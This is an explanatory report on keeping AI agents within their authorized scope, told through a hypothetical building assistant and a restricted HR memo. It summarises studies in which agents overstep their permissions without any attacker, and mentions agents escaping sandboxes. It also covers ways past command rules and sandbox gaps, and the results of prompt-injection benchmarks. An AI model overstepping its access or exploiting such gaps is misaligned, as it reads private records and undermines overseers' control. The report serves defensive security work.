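Another model also played the user in these tests. It always replied, and it had instructions to refuse anything on the unauthorized list. The facilities manager, by contrast, is asleep at 2:20 a.m., and once awake she might approve a vague request such as "May I check related documents?" without realizing that it covers the personnel folder. Zhang and colleagues say studies with real people are needed before anyone concludes that asking for permission causes agents to stay in scope.

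### What the rates mean for a real office

An average of the four sets of rates would not describe any real situation. On ScopeBench, an agent has to fail its task to stay in scope, while on AuthorizationBench it can always succeed without leaving scope. The studies also define overstepping differently, so the same run could be an overstep in one study and acceptable in another. For example, Caldwell and colleagues would count the assistant's request for the memo even if the server refused it, provided the instructions had ruled the folder out. Qu and colleagues count only actions that change something or read from a sensitive place.

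The rates also don't show how often agents overstep in everyday use, because the researchers chose tasks that would tempt the agents. Cao and colleagues tested each task in eight runs with two models. A task passed automatically only if the agent took an unauthorized shortcut in at least two runs and made the calls needed to complete the work in at least one. The other tasks went back for revision, and a person reviewed any that still failed. The researchers call the result a stress test. Caldwell and colleagues say their rates are best read as an upper bound on how often the same agents would overstep if they also had a permitted way to reach the goal.

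The chance that the assistant oversteps on a given night is q × p, where q is the chance that a tempting route to the memo comes up that night and p is the chance that the assistant takes it if it does. These studies estimate something like p in situations that the researchers designed, but none of them measures q, which depends on how often a real job presents such a route.

If p is 0.2, close to the overall AuthorizationBench rate, and a temptation comes up on one night in 50 (q = 0.02), the assistant oversteps on 0.4% of nights. Treating the nights as independent, the chance of at least one overstep in a year is 1 − 0.996^365, or about 77%. If a temptation comes up on only one night in 1,000, the chance is about 7%. The office can't learn from the benchmarks which of these rates is closer to its own, but it can lower q by using a search tool that doesn't cover the personnel folder, which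 leads to far fewer temptations.

Real lapses aren't independent either. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times in every configuration. A single run finished the task within scope 75.7% of the time. If each run had the same independent chance of doing so, all three would succeed about 43% of the time, but all three succeeded 63.6% of the time. Some combinations of task and agent therefore go wrong repeatedly, while others hardly ever do. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in the three models that drifted most. If one of them overstepped on a task at all, it did so in about 83% to 86% of its runs on that task.

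For the office, this means that a month of nights without incident is weak evidence of what the assistant will do the first time a search returns the memo. If it reads the memo then, it may well do so every time the same search comes up. Testing it in many different situations would reveal more than repeating one.

The studies show that agents go beyond their authorization without an attacker, on tasks they can complete, and often when a permitted route is available. All 24 AuthorizationBench configurations did so. The lowest rate in the main Overeager-Bench results was one run in 485, for OpenHands with the model MiniMax-M2.7. A low rate is therefore possible in some settings, but this result came from coding chores and doesn't show that the same combination would avoid opening a personnel file while investigating a forced door.

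None of the four studies tested GPT-6 Astra, but at least one developer has treated this kind of failure as a reason to withhold a newer model. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

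## How do permissions stop an agent from opening a file?

Permissions are the rules that an access control applies to each request. If the rules are correct and nothing bypasses the access control, a request for a restricted file fails no matter how often the model makes it.

### One request through the gate

At 2:20 a.m. the building assistant finds the memo's file name in a list of search results and requests to open it. The harness sends the gate a request that lists the assistant's account, the operation (read) and the memo. The gate takes the account from the login that the harness used and ignores anything the model wrote about itself, because a model could falsely claim to be the head of HR. The gate finds no rule that lets this account read the file, so it denies the request and logs the time, account, operation, file and decision. The model receives an error message.

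The office didn't need a rule against reading the memo, because this gate denies anything the rules don't allow. By contrast, OpenCode, one of eleven coding agents whose source code *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines, allows work inside the project folder by default and asks the user about a few exceptions, such as files outside that folder. If HR saved the memo in the project folder, the agent could read it.

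When several rules match a request, Claude Code and OpenCode choose between them differently. Claude Code checks rules that deny, then rules that ask the user, then rules that allow, and applies the first match, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). OpenCode applies the last matching rule. If the office wrote one rule denying access to the investigations folder and then another allowing access to the whole server, Claude Code would deny access to the memo and OpenCode would allow it.

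The log is useful even when the gate works, because the manager can see in the morning that the assistant tried to open the memo. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a gate that logs every denial with the rule that produced it, which makes it easier to tell whether the agent overstepped or the rule was badly written.

### Three properties of a sound gate

In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson wrote that a permission check people can rely on must run on every access, be impossible for anyone it controls to tamper with, and be small enough for someone to verify.

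A permission check in front of the file server doesn't cover every access if the search tool keeps its own copy of each document's text. A search could then return the text of a restricted memo without anyone opening the file.

An agent that can write to the office's permissions file can tamper with the rules and give itself access to the memo. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) addresses one version of this problem, in which the rules come with a project that teammates or outsiders can edit. Its solution is to ignore any rule in the project that widens access until a person has marked the folder as trusted.

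Small gates can still contain mistakes, but people are more likely to find them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) introduces ScopeGate, which checks agents' payments and other actions using a decision procedure of about 20 lines. An early version allowed a payment whose amount was not a valid number. Mellafe Zuvic's tests caught the mistake, and the current version denies anything it cannot confirm is within the limit.

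The gate also depends on other software to translate a tool call into an operation and an object. If the office's tool catalog lists "export weekly report" as reading the maintenance log, but the tool actually reads the whole server, the gate will approve a call that exposes the memo.

### Rows and columns

An access matrix shows who may do what. It has a row for each user or program and a column for each object.

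| | Door events | Camera alerts | Maintenance log | Investigations folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building assistant | read | read | read | none |
| Night guard | read | read | none | none |
| Facilities manager | read | read | read, write | read |
| Head of HR | none | none | none | read, write |

The facilities manager has no business reading about investigations, but she runs the server's backups, so her account can open the folder.

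A real server has thousands of files, and most cells in the matrix would be empty, so systems store it in pieces. An access-control list is one column, stored with the object. The list for the investigations folder has two entries, one for the facilities manager and one for the head of HR. A capability list is one row, stored with the user or program. The assistant's list has three entries, each a token for reading one kind of data.

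The office can find out who can read the memo by checking one access-control list. To find out everything the assistant can open, it would have to check every object's list on the server, whereas a capability list gives the answer directly. Taking access away is easier with access-control lists, because the office only has to delete a line. With capabilities, if the assistant has passed copies of a token to other programs, the office needs some way to cancel them all.

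Under an access-control list, a program names a file, and the system checks which account the program is running under. With capabilities, the program has to present a token for that file, so whoever gave the program the token has already decided that it should have access.

### The guard and the manager's account

To get started quickly, the office installs the assistant under the facilities manager's account. One evening the night guard asks it what information the office has about the back door. The assistant searches the server, finds the memo and requests it. The gate allows the request because a rule lets the manager's account read the folder. The assistant then gives the guard a summary of the memo, which his own row of the matrix does not let him open.

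The gate applied its rules correctly, and the guard's question was reasonable. The problem is the assistant's ambient authority, meaning access that comes with the account it runs under and requires no token for the particular file. The assistant used the manager's access to answer the guard's request, and the gate had no information showing that the request came from the guard.

Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. It had permission to write to a system folder so that it could record usage statistics, but the folder also held the billing records. A user who couldn't write to the billing file told the compiler to save its debugging output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

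Giving the assistant its own account would keep the memo from the guard, because the assistant's row has no entry for the investigations folder. But the assistant may read the maintenance log, so the guard could still learn what is in it by asking, even though he may not read it himself. The gate could check both rows and allow only what both the guard and the assistant may do, but then the harness has to report reliably who asked. On an ordinary night shift nobody has asked anything, so the gate can check only the assistant's row.

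Common software for building agents leaves it to the developer to check what an agent asks a tool to do. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools or actions an agent gets, but by default none of them checks the specific values in each call against a policy before running it. In the office, the developer could allow the assistant to search documents, and the software would then accept whatever folder the model named. It might reject a folder name in the wrong format, but "personnel investigations" is in the right format, so the search would run.

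ScopeGate adds the missing check. It denied all 48 unauthorized calls that Mellafe Zuvic prepared, as well as 29 attempts by a model that saw the reason for each denial and had 40 rounds to find a way through. In a separate test, it allowed all ten harmless calls. Mellafe Zuvic presents these results as evidence about those particular attacks, not as proof that nobody could get past ScopeGate.

### The life of a capability

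A capability combines the name of an object with permission to use it. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) built a gate that issues a capability for each tool call an agent tries to make.

The agent requests a token to read door events and states its purpose. AgentCap's policy engine, which is ordinary software, not an AI model, then runs seven checks, including whether the policy permits that purpose for that tool and whether the new token would form a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds. If every check passes, the engine issues a digitally signed token that specifies the agent, operation, object, session, expiry time and number of calls. Changing any of these invalidates the signature, so the agent cannot forge a token or expand its access by altering one it holds.

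In many capability systems, the holder can narrow a token by deriving a weaker one from it. For example, the assistant might use a token for all door events to derive one for the back door only.

*Delegation.* The assistant may give some of its access to a second agent that writes up incidents. AgentCap allows this only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d,

where a is the operation, r the object, b the number of calls allowed, e the expiry time and d how many more times the holders may pass the access on. The symbols with a prime belong to the new token. If the assistant's token allows 20 calls until 2:50 a.m. and has d = 2, the second agent might get 5 calls until 2:40 with d = 1. It could pass the access on once more, and then the chain would end. (AgentCap requires the object to stay the same, so the assistant could not use this step to narrow its token to the back door.)

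*Expiry.* In the example policy for a bank, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment.

The gate can revoke a token before it expires. AgentCap does this when an agent's requests look suspicious. It keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each denied request or other anomaly. By default, AgentCap removes an agent's write permission after two anomalies in a row and isolates the agent after three.

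Suppose the assistant holds only a token for door events, sees the memo's name and tries to open it. If it presents that token, the gate rejects it because the token is for a different object. If the model edits the token, the signature check fails. The assistant can request a new token, but the policy contains no grant for the memo, so the policy engine refuses and logs the attempt. The guard's request fails for the same reason. All this assumes that the file server accepts only tokens. If it also accepts the manager's login and the assistant still has that login, the assistant can bypass the tokens.

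The limit also keeps the assistant from reading the maintenance log, so it can't find out that a locksmith was due and may wake the manager unnecessarily.

### What happened when researchers tested such systems

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks of prompt injection.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Drop in tasks completed when not under attack |
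|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from one run of the benchmark, with models that are no longer current. Most of the protection doesn't depend on the model, though. Each check adds less than 0.2 milliseconds.

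Some attacks still worked on GPT-4o because the attacker wanted the agent to write something in its reply, and a gate on tools doesn't control replies. Others worked because the policy had not marked a sensitive value for checking, or had not labeled the field that the attacker's text came from.

The assistant could also read too much without any attacker, as agents did in AuthorizationBench. AgentCap works partly by checking whether sensitive values in a call, such as the recipient of a payment, came from an untrustworthy source. That check would not help if the model opened the memo because it looked relevant. The gate would stop the model only if the policy had no grant covering the memo.

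#### Access that ends with the subtask

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies what happens to access that an agent needed for only part of a task. Its gate for coding agents, PORTICO, starts from a written contract that lists the files an agent may use from the beginning and those it may request later. When the agent requests a file from the second group, PORTICO issues a temporary token. The token expires on an event that PORTICO can observe directly, such as a test passing, and not on the model's claim that it has finished.

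One experiment compared PORTICO with an identical system that never took tokens back. In ten runs, both systems completed the task and stayed within the contract. When the agent tried to read the temporary file again afterwards, PORTICO denied all ten attempts and the other system allowed all ten. This confirms that revocation works as designed, but it doesn't show how often leftover access does damage.

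PORTICO also interfered with some legitimate work. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of allowed tools. Without the temporary tokens, the success rate fell to 21%, because many tasks needed a file that was not in the initial set.

The office could handle the guards' incident log in the same way, giving the assistant access when an alarm goes off and ending it when someone resets the panel. Revoking access stops the assistant from opening the log again, but anything the model has already read stays in the conversation.

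#### Web pages and programming languages

An agent that works through a web browser receives whole pages instead of files. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that hides the parts of a page an agent has no permission to see before the agent sees the page. In one demonstration, an agent with permission to read the June 2026 calendar could not read the July calendar or add an event on 29 June. The researchers triggered these requests themselves and report no error rates, so the demonstrations show only that the design can work.

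AC4A leaves visible any part of a page that nobody has assigned to a protected resource. This spares people from describing every heading and logo, but any sensitive part they forget to describe stays visible. Sharma and Grossman warn that the descriptions can become outdated when a page is redesigned. If the door system's web page gained a panel of personnel notes, the assistant could read it until someone updated the descriptions.

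*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) puts the check into the programming language. The agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell, a language that can track which outside effects a program may have. The function that reads a file accepts only a capability, a token that grants access to that file. If a program passes the file's name as text instead, the language's checker rejects the program before it runs. The agent can narrow a capability for a folder to one file inside it, and the software rejects any path that leads out of the folder. Zhou and colleagues measured how well their system enforces labels on data, but they give no comparable results for file access.

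### Rules that match the text of a command

Coding agents often work by typing commands, and many products protect files with rules that match the text of those commands. For example, the office might block any command that contains the words "personnel investigations". Suppose the assistant runs an old script called "weekly summary", which opens every folder on the server. The command doesn't mention the investigations folder, so the rule allows it, and the memo may end up in the summary. A program can open files that its command doesn't name, so a gate has to check each file as the program opens it.

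*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes using such rules to keep a coding agent from reading part of a scientific program. Roy listed fifteen ways the protected text could reach the agent. The permission rules covered three of them. A sandbox covered nine, including two of those three, and five had no protection. He saw only two of the routes refused in practice, and based most of the classifications on reading the documentation and reasoning about it. The counts describe his own setup and do not measure how often an agent would get through.

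His list of forbidden commands grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks, although it protected only two locations. The first three revisions added 135 command names. The last revision added none, but it blocked 15 commands for the protected file that the list had previously blocked only for the protected folder. Each rule is simple, but the list is too long to meet Anderson's requirement that someone be able to verify it.

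Command rules also block harmless work. Roy counted 64 refusals over seven weeks. In 54 of them, only one command in a chain of several had triggered a rule, but the refusal blocked the whole chain.

OpenCode analyzes the grammar of commands to work out which files some of them refer to, but this would not show which files "weekly summary" opens. Complicated parsing can also go wrong. Zhou and colleagues cite a fault reported in March 2026 that caused Claude Code to check only part of some compound commands.

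In Roy's case, the agent also needs to run a compiler that reads the protected files. A path rule that allows the compiler to read them would also allow the agent to read them through the compiler. He suggests putting the files under a separate account and letting the agent use them only through a program that returns a limited answer. The office could do this with its mobility records by having a program owned by HR produce the evacuation list, so that the assistant would never open a record.

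### Who writes the policy?

A permission check enforces whatever policy it is given, even a bad one. Someone has to decide that the assistant may read the maintenance log but not the investigations folder, and nobody can foresee every document it might need. If a model infers the policy from the task instead, the office is again relying on a model's judgement, which the check was meant to replace.

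Mellafe Zuvic argues that letting the model set its own limits would be circular, because malicious text that changes the model's request could also change the rule for checking it. He therefore requires people to write the whole policy without using a model's output, even when they prepare it in advance.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies by hand and did not change them during the tests. They also tested Progent, in which the agent's own model writes the policies as it works. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 78.4% of ordinary tasks under AgentCap and 68.0% under Progent, and fewer attacks succeeded under AgentCap. The policies written by the model often blocked legitimate calls because the calls contained values the policies didn't cover. But Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao could read the benchmark's task descriptions before they wrote their policies, while the facilities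 manager doesn't know what will happen tonight. The comparison shows that a good handwritten policy can work better than a generated one, but it doesn't measure how often people will write a good one.

People make mistakes in policies too. AgentCap includes a program that checks for conflicts between rules, and it found a permission that no agent could obtain in a policy for a customer-service agent. Such a program can find contradictions and risky combinations of permissions, but it cannot detect that the office meant to leave out a folder.

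#### Letting the model propose

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, which gives the model a smaller part in writing the policy. The user first sets the outer limit by selecting files and destinations. For each step, a model proposes a lease, a short-lived capability, and a fixed program decides whether to accept it. The program also checks where each part of the lease came from. If a user asks for a report in one project and a document the agent reads contains an instruction to use another, the program rejects the change because only the user may choose the project.

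The facilities manager might select door events, camera alerts and the maintenance log. The model could then propose a lease for one log entry, but the program would reject a lease for the memo, whatever reasons the model gave. The program still relies on the model's judgement within the limits she set, where a mistake might mean reading the wrong log entry. If she selects "all documents" to save time, the memo is within those limits, and only the model's judgement can keep it from being read.

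Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 recorded security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and their program accepted no unsafe ones. When the program stopped tracking sources and treated everything the agent had read as one trusted source, it wrongly accepted 94% of the events it should have denied. The researchers have not yet measured how often attacks succeed against a complete, working agent, or tested attackers who adapt to the system.

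#### Asking the user

When the gate denies a request, AC4A can ask the user for permission. It can also have a model work out which permission is missing, then either wait for the user to approve it or grant it without waiting. Sharma and Grossman say this last mode is not secure and suits only experiments or cases where a log is enough. In the office, it would let the agent open the memo shortly after the gate denied access.

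Users can write general rules once to avoid the tiring work of approving every request. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested such rules with 113 participants who had no professional software background and who supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), the participants' rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

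*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), which compares developers' written security rules with the controls in Claude Code, notes that people often want rules that an access-control system cannot express. The instruction to use the documents only to explain an alarm is one such rule.

These evaluations support the conclusion that software outside the model can reliably enforce a correctly written policy, but none of them measures how well an ordinary office would write one. Santos-Grueiro says he did not measure how long PORTICO's contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same contract. Sharma and Grossman leave open what a good set of permissions is.

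That is still a substantial gain, because people can read a written policy before the night shift begins, and a planted instruction at 2:20 a.m. does not change it. The building assistant is also an easier case than most. It does the same job every night and its row in the matrix has only three entries, while a coding agent may need different files for every task.

Even a short policy needs maintenance, because a permission for a folder also covers files people save there later. If a supervisor saves a copy of the memo in the floor plans folder and the assistant opens it, the log will record the read as authorized.

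## What does a sandbox keep out of reach?

A sandbox also limits programs that rules about commands miss, such as the "weekly summary" script that opens every folder. In its account of building a Windows sandbox for its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI explains that the operating system starts a command with reduced permissions, and the same limits apply to every program the command starts. If the building assistant runs the script in a sandbox that excludes the investigations folder, the script can't open the memo either.

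Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training mainly makes failures less likely, while a sandbox limits the damage. The sandbox therefore helps even when nobody knows how often the assistant will misjudge what it may read.

### What goes in and what stays out

A small program outside the sandbox copies new door events, occupancy counts and camera alerts into a folder that the assistant can read but not change. The assistant writes its reports to another folder. Over the network, it can reach the company that runs its model. It can also look up older door events through a proxy, a program that passes its requests on to the door system. The document server, the manager's login and the key to the door system stay outside the sandbox, where the assistant can't reach them.

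While looking for an explanation of the forced door, the assistant might try any of the following.

| What the assistant tries | What stops it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open the memo by its file name | Chosen folders | No such file in the sandbox |
| Correct a door event that looks wrong | Read-only feed | The change fails |
| Use the manager's saved login | Separate account | Her saved logins are unreadable |
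| Attach the backup disk in the same computer | Limit on system calls | The operating system refuses |
| Connect to the document server | Network allowlist | No connection |
| Read the key to the door system | Credentials held outside | Only a placeholder is there |

### Files and accounts

Limiting the agent to chosen folders does the most to protect the memo, but some agent sandboxes don't restrict reading this way. By default, Codex can write only to its workspace, the folder it is working in, but it can read most of what its user can read. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that compilers and other tools need files from across the computer, so restricting reads to the workspace would break many ordinary jobs. OpenAI acknowledges that sensitive files may therefore stay readable. If the office installed an agent with these defaults on the computer where the facilities manager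 keeps the server's backups, the sandboxed agent could read the memo unless the office restricted its read access.

An assistant that runs under its own account doesn't automatically get the manager's access. *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026) describes two local accounts that Codex can create on Windows to run commands. One is for commands that may use the network, and firewall rules block outgoing connections from the other. Both can open only what someone has explicitly granted them. The assistant's account should also have no administrator rights, so that it can't give itself more access.

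### System calls and the network

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. These requests are known as system calls. The assistant needs the calls for reading and writing files, but it never has to attach a disk or inspect another program's memory, so the sandbox can block the calls that do those things. Blocking them also leaves fewer parts of the kernel where a program could exploit a flaw.

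*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux tool that restricts which files, network connections and system calls a program can use, without needing administrator rights. In a test on one workstation, the tool added only about 5 milliseconds to a program's start-up time.

A network allowlist names the addresses a program may contact and blocks the rest. In Codex, a rule for one host name matches only that host, and a deny rule always overrides an allow rule, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex's network rules also block private addresses by default, even when an allowed host name resolves to one. That would keep the assistant from reaching the document server, which is on the office's own network.

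It would also block the door system, so the office would have to add an exception for that one address. If someone allowed all local addresses to save time, commands could reach the document server too. The rules also apply only after someone turns them on. Codex starts with no network access, but if a user turns on the network without the rules, commands get unrestricted outgoing access.

File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any sensitive file it can read, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Even a short allowlist leaves some risk, because any outgoing connection can leak what the agent can read, as Anthropic's guide to sandboxes for Claude Code warns. The guide adds that a sandbox doesn't change what goes to the model,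 so the text of every file the agent reads still goes to the company that runs the model.

### Credentials held outside

When the assistant looks up older door events, another program can present the required key. In Strands Box, a sandbox from Amazon's cloud division AWS, the agent holds a placeholder and a gateway replaces it with the real key as the request leaves, according to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026). Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* describes a similar design.

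In one AuthorizationBench run, Gemini 3.8 Flash listed its environment variables, where programs often keep keys. With this arrangement, it would have found placeholders. Codex's cloud version removes the secrets before the agent starts work, but that wouldn't suit an assistant that has to query the door system all night.

A placeholder prevents the assistant from copying the key, but it can still use the key through the gateway. If that key also unlocks doors, the assistant may be able to unlock them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) therefore recommends short-lived credentials that work only for one task and one resource, much like capability tokens. The office should ask its door vendor for a key that can only read events.

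### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a group of programs its own view of files, accounts and the network, but those programs run on the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. If an agent in a container exploited a flaw in the shared kernel, it could reach everything on the host. The same flaw in a virtual machine's kernel would give the agent control of only the virtual machine. The agent would need a second flaw, in the software that imitates the computer, to reach the host.

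The extra protection has drawbacks. Wang and Zheng note that containers and microVMs, which are slimmed-down virtual machines, need more privileges and take longer to start than their tool, and that someone has to maintain the disk images they start from. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes a product that runs coding agents in microVMs. OpenAI uses neither containers nor virtual machines for Codex on a developer's own computer, because the setup of such a computer is often hard to reproduce elsewhere. These drawbacks hardly matter for the building assistant, which uses a few fixed tools and runs all night, so a virtual machine seems the better choice.

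*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a researcher who tested a virtual machine with GPT-5.6-Cyber and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent skilled at hacking. In 2026, developers including OpenAI reported that their own agents had escaped the environments meant to contain them.

A more ordinary problem is that part of the agent may run outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, the built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but the agent's file tools and connections to outside tools run directly on the host. The memo could reach the model through one of those tools without any command leaving the sandbox. Putting the whole agent in a container or virtual machine closes this gap for tools that run on the same computer. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) takes another approach, in which the agent sends every command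 to a separate sandbox that can access only chosen folders and hosts.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that a sandbox works only if nothing relevant bypasses it. In its example, an agent called IronClaw runs a tool in a sandbox when it calls the tool directly, but not when the call goes through a separate tool server.

A sandbox also has to be running to block access. On GitLab's platform for coding agents, if a job's sandbox cannot start, the job runs without one by default and leaves only a warning in the log. Administrators can now make such jobs fail instead.

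### The widest thing it can reach

A sandbox is only as restrictive as the least restricted service it lets an agent reach. GitLab notes that each service on an allowlist adds to what an agent can reach, because an agent that takes over the service can use its connections. Often the agent doesn't have to take over the service, because the service will respond to its ordinary requests.

Let F be the set of files in the sandbox, and let Aᵢ be everything that the i-th permitted service will return when the assistant asks. With n services, the assistant can read

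F ∪ A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ,

which means anything that is in at least one of these sets. Leaving the memo out of F achieves nothing if any of the services will return it.

Suppose the manager links the reports folder to her own computer so that she can read the night's reports at home. If the link copies files in both directions, anything she saves in her copy of the folder also appears in the sandbox. Or suppose someone adds the office's search service to the allowlist so that the assistant can find the locksmith's entry in the maintenance log. The search service runs under an account that can open every folder, and it returns the memo. This is another case of the confused deputy, with the search service acting on the assistant's behalf. The proxy to the door system could cause the same problem if it passes on requests for any address in the office.

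The sandbox works as designed in all these cases, so the office can't find the problem by checking its list of folders. It also has to find out what each connected service can open under that service's own account.

Isolation also doesn't control how an agent uses a tool it is allowed to have. Strands Box addresses this by sending the agent's commands, tool calls and network traffic through checkpoints that share a record of what the agent has done. A rule could, for example, block outgoing web requests after the agent has read from a folder of customer data. But if an administrator gives the agent direct access to a file, its reads of that file don't pass through the checkpoints. Marc Brooker of AWS concedes that the extra code leaves more room for bugs, which could let an agent bypass the policy.

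### What NVIDIA and OpenAI require

NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, wrote *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The guidance treats three controls on coding agents as mandatory and the others as recommended. OpenAI has no equivalent list. Its enterprise guide calls for limits on files, networks and processes but doesn't prescribe specific components, so the closest comparison is with Codex's default settings.

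| Control | NVIDIA's red team | OpenAI's Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Block connections to arbitrary sites | Mandatory | Network off by default |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Blocked unless approved |
| Block changes to the agent's configuration | Mandatory | Its configuration folder is read-only by default |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Broad reading allowed by default |
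| Run under a separate account | Recommended where possible | Available on Windows |
| Use a separate kernel | Recommended | Not used on a developer's own computer |
| Keep secrets away from the agent | Recommended | Cloud version removes them before the agent starts |

NVIDIA chose its mandatory controls to stop the most serious prompt injection attacks, in which an outsider tries to take over the computer or send data out. The office also worries that the assistant will read the memo by mistake and mention it to the night guard. The mandatory controls do little to prevent this, because it involves no attack and no data leaves the building. The office should therefore treat the block on outside reads as mandatory too.

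OpenAI is stricter with its own staff. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes settings that restrict Codex to its two sandboxed modes, let it contact approved sites freely, and make it ask before contacting unfamiliar ones. Codex keeps its login credentials in the operating system's protected store. The limit on sandbox modes is what OpenAI's *Managed configuration* calls a requirement, which users can't override, unlike a default, which they can change during a session. The office should set its own limits as requirements, because someone in a hurry may switch them off if they are only defaults.

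### Why approval prompts wear out

Sandboxes block some legitimate work, so the agent can usually ask a person for permission to go further. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. 720 of them had to leave the sandbox, and under manual approval each would have interrupted someone. A second model reviewed them instead and denied seven. The proportions depend on the work and the sandbox, and the reviewer may have made mistakes. But if the figures are roughly right, a person would see about 100 requests for each one worth refusing.

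People who face so many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. But Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were shown a clearly dangerous command in one prompt partway through a coding session. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

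The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start.

A careful reader can also miss a danger that the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent's actions to go ahead without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command without its effect on files. If the assistant asked the manager for permission to run "weekly summary", she couldn't see from the request that the script opens the memo.

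Some users turn off the permission prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any program.

Both companies now offer a model that reviews requests in the user's place. In Anthropic's experiment, its reviewer blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. OpenAI's denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent did more than it should. Both results are much better than a tired person's, but Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to provide guarantees. OpenAI's reviewer also examines only actions that already need approval. If the sandbox lets the assistant read the whole computer, the assistant can open the memo without any review.

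OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises correcting the sandbox's boundary first when too many routine actions need review. The building assistant's job doesn't change, so after a couple of weeks the office could see which harmless requests keep failing. It could then add the folders or addresses those requests need, after checking what each addition would let the assistant reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because it takes this kind of continuing work.

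Any other request can wait until the manager is awake, but she shouldn't be able to approve everything. NVIDIA recommends a company-wide list of critical files that no user's approval can unlock, and the investigations folder should be on it.

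## How are restricted documents kept out of an AI assistant's search results?

The building assistant sometimes needs a document that nobody thought to put in its sandbox, such as the log entry about the locksmith. The office could let the assistant search the whole server instead, but then the search software has to keep the memo out of the results.

### From a question to an answer

Many assistants answer questions about documents by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Beforehand, indexing software reads every document on the server, splits it into passages, and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages about similar subjects. It stores the embeddings in an index, usually with a copy of the text.

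When the assistant searches for "back door", the search software converts those words into an embedding too and finds the passages with the closest embeddings, which can include text from the memo. The harness adds the closest few passages to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer.

### Three places to filter

The office can exclude restricted passages before the search, remove them from the results, or give the model everything and tell it to withhold the restricted passages.

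If the software filters before the search, it compares the query only with passages the asker may read. Suppose the five passages closest to "back door" include three from the investigations folder, and the locksmith's entry comes sixth. Filtering first excludes that folder, so the search returns the five closest permitted passages, including the locksmith's entry.

If the software filters after the search, it finds the same five passages, discards three and returns two, without the locksmith's entry. Let D be all the passages on the server, P the ones the asker may read, and top₅(X) the five passages in X closest to the query. Filtering before the search returns top₅(D ∩ P), and filtering afterwards returns top₅(D) ∩ P. Both contain only passages in P, so both methods keep the memo's text from the model.

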